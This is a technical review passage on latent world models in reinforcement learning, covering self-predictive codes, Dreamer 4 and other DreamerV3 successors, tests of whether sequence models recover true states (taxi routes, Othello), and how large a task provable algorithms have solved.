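Some researchers leave out reconstruction to avoid storing noise in the latent state. *MuDreamer* (2024) removes reconstruction from DreamerV3. The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes Yann LeCun's proposal to predict abstract representations instead of pixels for the same reason. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) analyses these self-predictive representations and ones that predict observations, for single observations and for histories.

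A self-predictive code φ keeps everything that control needs if, for every observation x and action a, φ(x) and a determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next code. At the last step, the best achievable reward then depends on x only through φ(x). One step earlier, the best achievable total is the expected reward plus the average value of the next code under the best action, which also depends only on φ(x). Repeating this back to the first step shows that a policy that acts on the code can do as well as any policy that acts on the observations.

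This argument depends on the reward. Until the agent finds a reward, using the same code for every observation meets the condition perfectly, so Amortila and colleagues add optimism to their provable version. Misra and colleagues cite a proof that learning to group states based on rewards can take a number of samples exponential in the horizon.

The code also only has to preserve information relevant to the training reward. If a failure state and a safe state give the same reward and lead to the same codes, they can share a code without harming the policy. A verifier would therefore need to add failure to the signals the code must predict.

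### Successors to DreamerV3

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Dreamer 4 learned from recorded data alone to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It learns mostly from videos without action labels, plus a small amount of labelled data that shows the effects of actions. The counterexample with nine mazes, in which video alone can't identify the agent, suggests why the labelled data matter. Training on recordings also removes the exploration problem, as long as the recordings cover what the agent needs.

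Other changes are more modest. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) puts a transformer into DreamerV3 because its recurrent memory may not last long enough for tasks like collecting the diamond. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) notes that Dreamer follows only one sampled code in each imagined sequence, so it can miss other possible causes of an observation. Its modified version scored 4.5 per cent higher on one simulated game of tag, with 28 per cent less variance. None of these changes comes with a bound on the model's errors.

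### Do trained sequence models recover the states?

Good performance doesn't show that a network has found the underlying states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model has found them, in environments with deterministic transitions and a known set of states. The test uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which says that two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. This criterion is close to forward kinematic inseparability, which compares what follows two observations.

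Checking only the next move can be misleading. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A model that picks a column at random ignores the board, yet its next move is valid in more than 99 per cent of states. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their compression score checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Their distinction recall measures what share of the continuations that distinguish two different states also distinguish them under the model.

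"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" turned Manhattan taxi rides into sequences of directions, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One model was trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third on random walks. A perfect model would score 1 on all of the paper's metrics.

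| Training data | Sequences | Next turn valid | Position readable from network | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered distances | 31 million | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first model found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of its turns with the valid turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent of its turns, the share fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes more than 90 per cent of the time when they replaced half its turns.

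Results were similar for the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, while one trained on synthetic games had a compression score of 0.98 and a distinction recall of 1.00. In a logic puzzle about seating three people, GPT-4 solved every fully specified case but scored 0.21 on compression. The highest compression score among the eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier, was 0.53.

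For a verifier, low distinction is a more serious fault than low compression, because the model treats different states as the same. With low compression, the model treats one state as several, which wastes data and can produce inconsistent predictions, as it did in these tests. Even a perfect score would provide little evidence about rare failures, since the tests ignore any continuation containing a step with probability below 0.01.

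No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, but later work has used different measurements. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applies new probes, which read the board from a network's internal activity, to several language models. In Vafa and colleagues' Manhattan experiments, a probe found the position more than 90 per cent of the time in models that failed the other tests, so a probe alone isn't enough. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) asks models to write out a chess position after a series of moves, then compares the move sequences that are valid from the predicted and true positions. It treats success as strong evidence of an internal state, but failure as inconclusive because the model may just have formatted its answer badly.

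### How large the provable algorithms' tasks are

The largest task that HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK have solved is the 100-level lock, which has about 300 latent states. MusIK's runs there took at least 100 million steps, roughly DreamerV3's training budget in Minecraft, to train decoders with 384 weights each, while the default DreamerV3 has 200 million parameters. AC-State and STEEL had even fewer states to find. AC-State learned nine positions of a robot arm from camera images, and STEEL learned 68 positions in a maze.

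In these experiments, Misra and colleagues borrowed the Gumbel-softmax trick from deep learning to train HOMER's labels. The trick replaces a discrete choice with a smooth approximation so that gradient descent can work. DreamerV3 uses a related technique for its discrete codes. HOMER's training was more stable when it began without discrete labels.

None of the deep baselines tested on the lock was a world model, the strongest kind of deep agent, and Hafner and colleagues didn't compare DreamerV3 with any of the provable algorithms.

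### Scale or coverage

Practitioners defend deep latent world models mainly by pointing to the range of tasks they handle. DreamerV3 uses the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from simulated robots to Atari games. On two tasks, Hafner and colleagues increased the model from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and each increase raised the score and reduced the interaction needed. Vafa, whose own tests found incoherent world models, called DreamerV3's results "fantastic" in Scientific American (2025). If a network keeps improving this way, an engineer who only wants a high average score has little reason to identify the exact states.

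The Manhattan models suggest that scale alone is not enough. The second model had ten times as many training sequences and 17 times as many parameters as the first, yet distinction recall rose only from 0.20 to 0.24 and the compression score fell. The third model was the same size as the second but trained on three times as much data, generated by random walks, and its recall was 1.00. The data's coverage seems to have mattered more than its quantity. This supports the practitioners' emphasis on broad data, but the need for coverage is also why theorists build policy covers. Random walks cover Manhattan well, whereas in a combination lock they almost never get past the first few levels.

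Benchmark scores can't resolve the disagreement about rare states, because a controller that fails in one episode out of 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance of completing a 100-episode evaluation without a failure.
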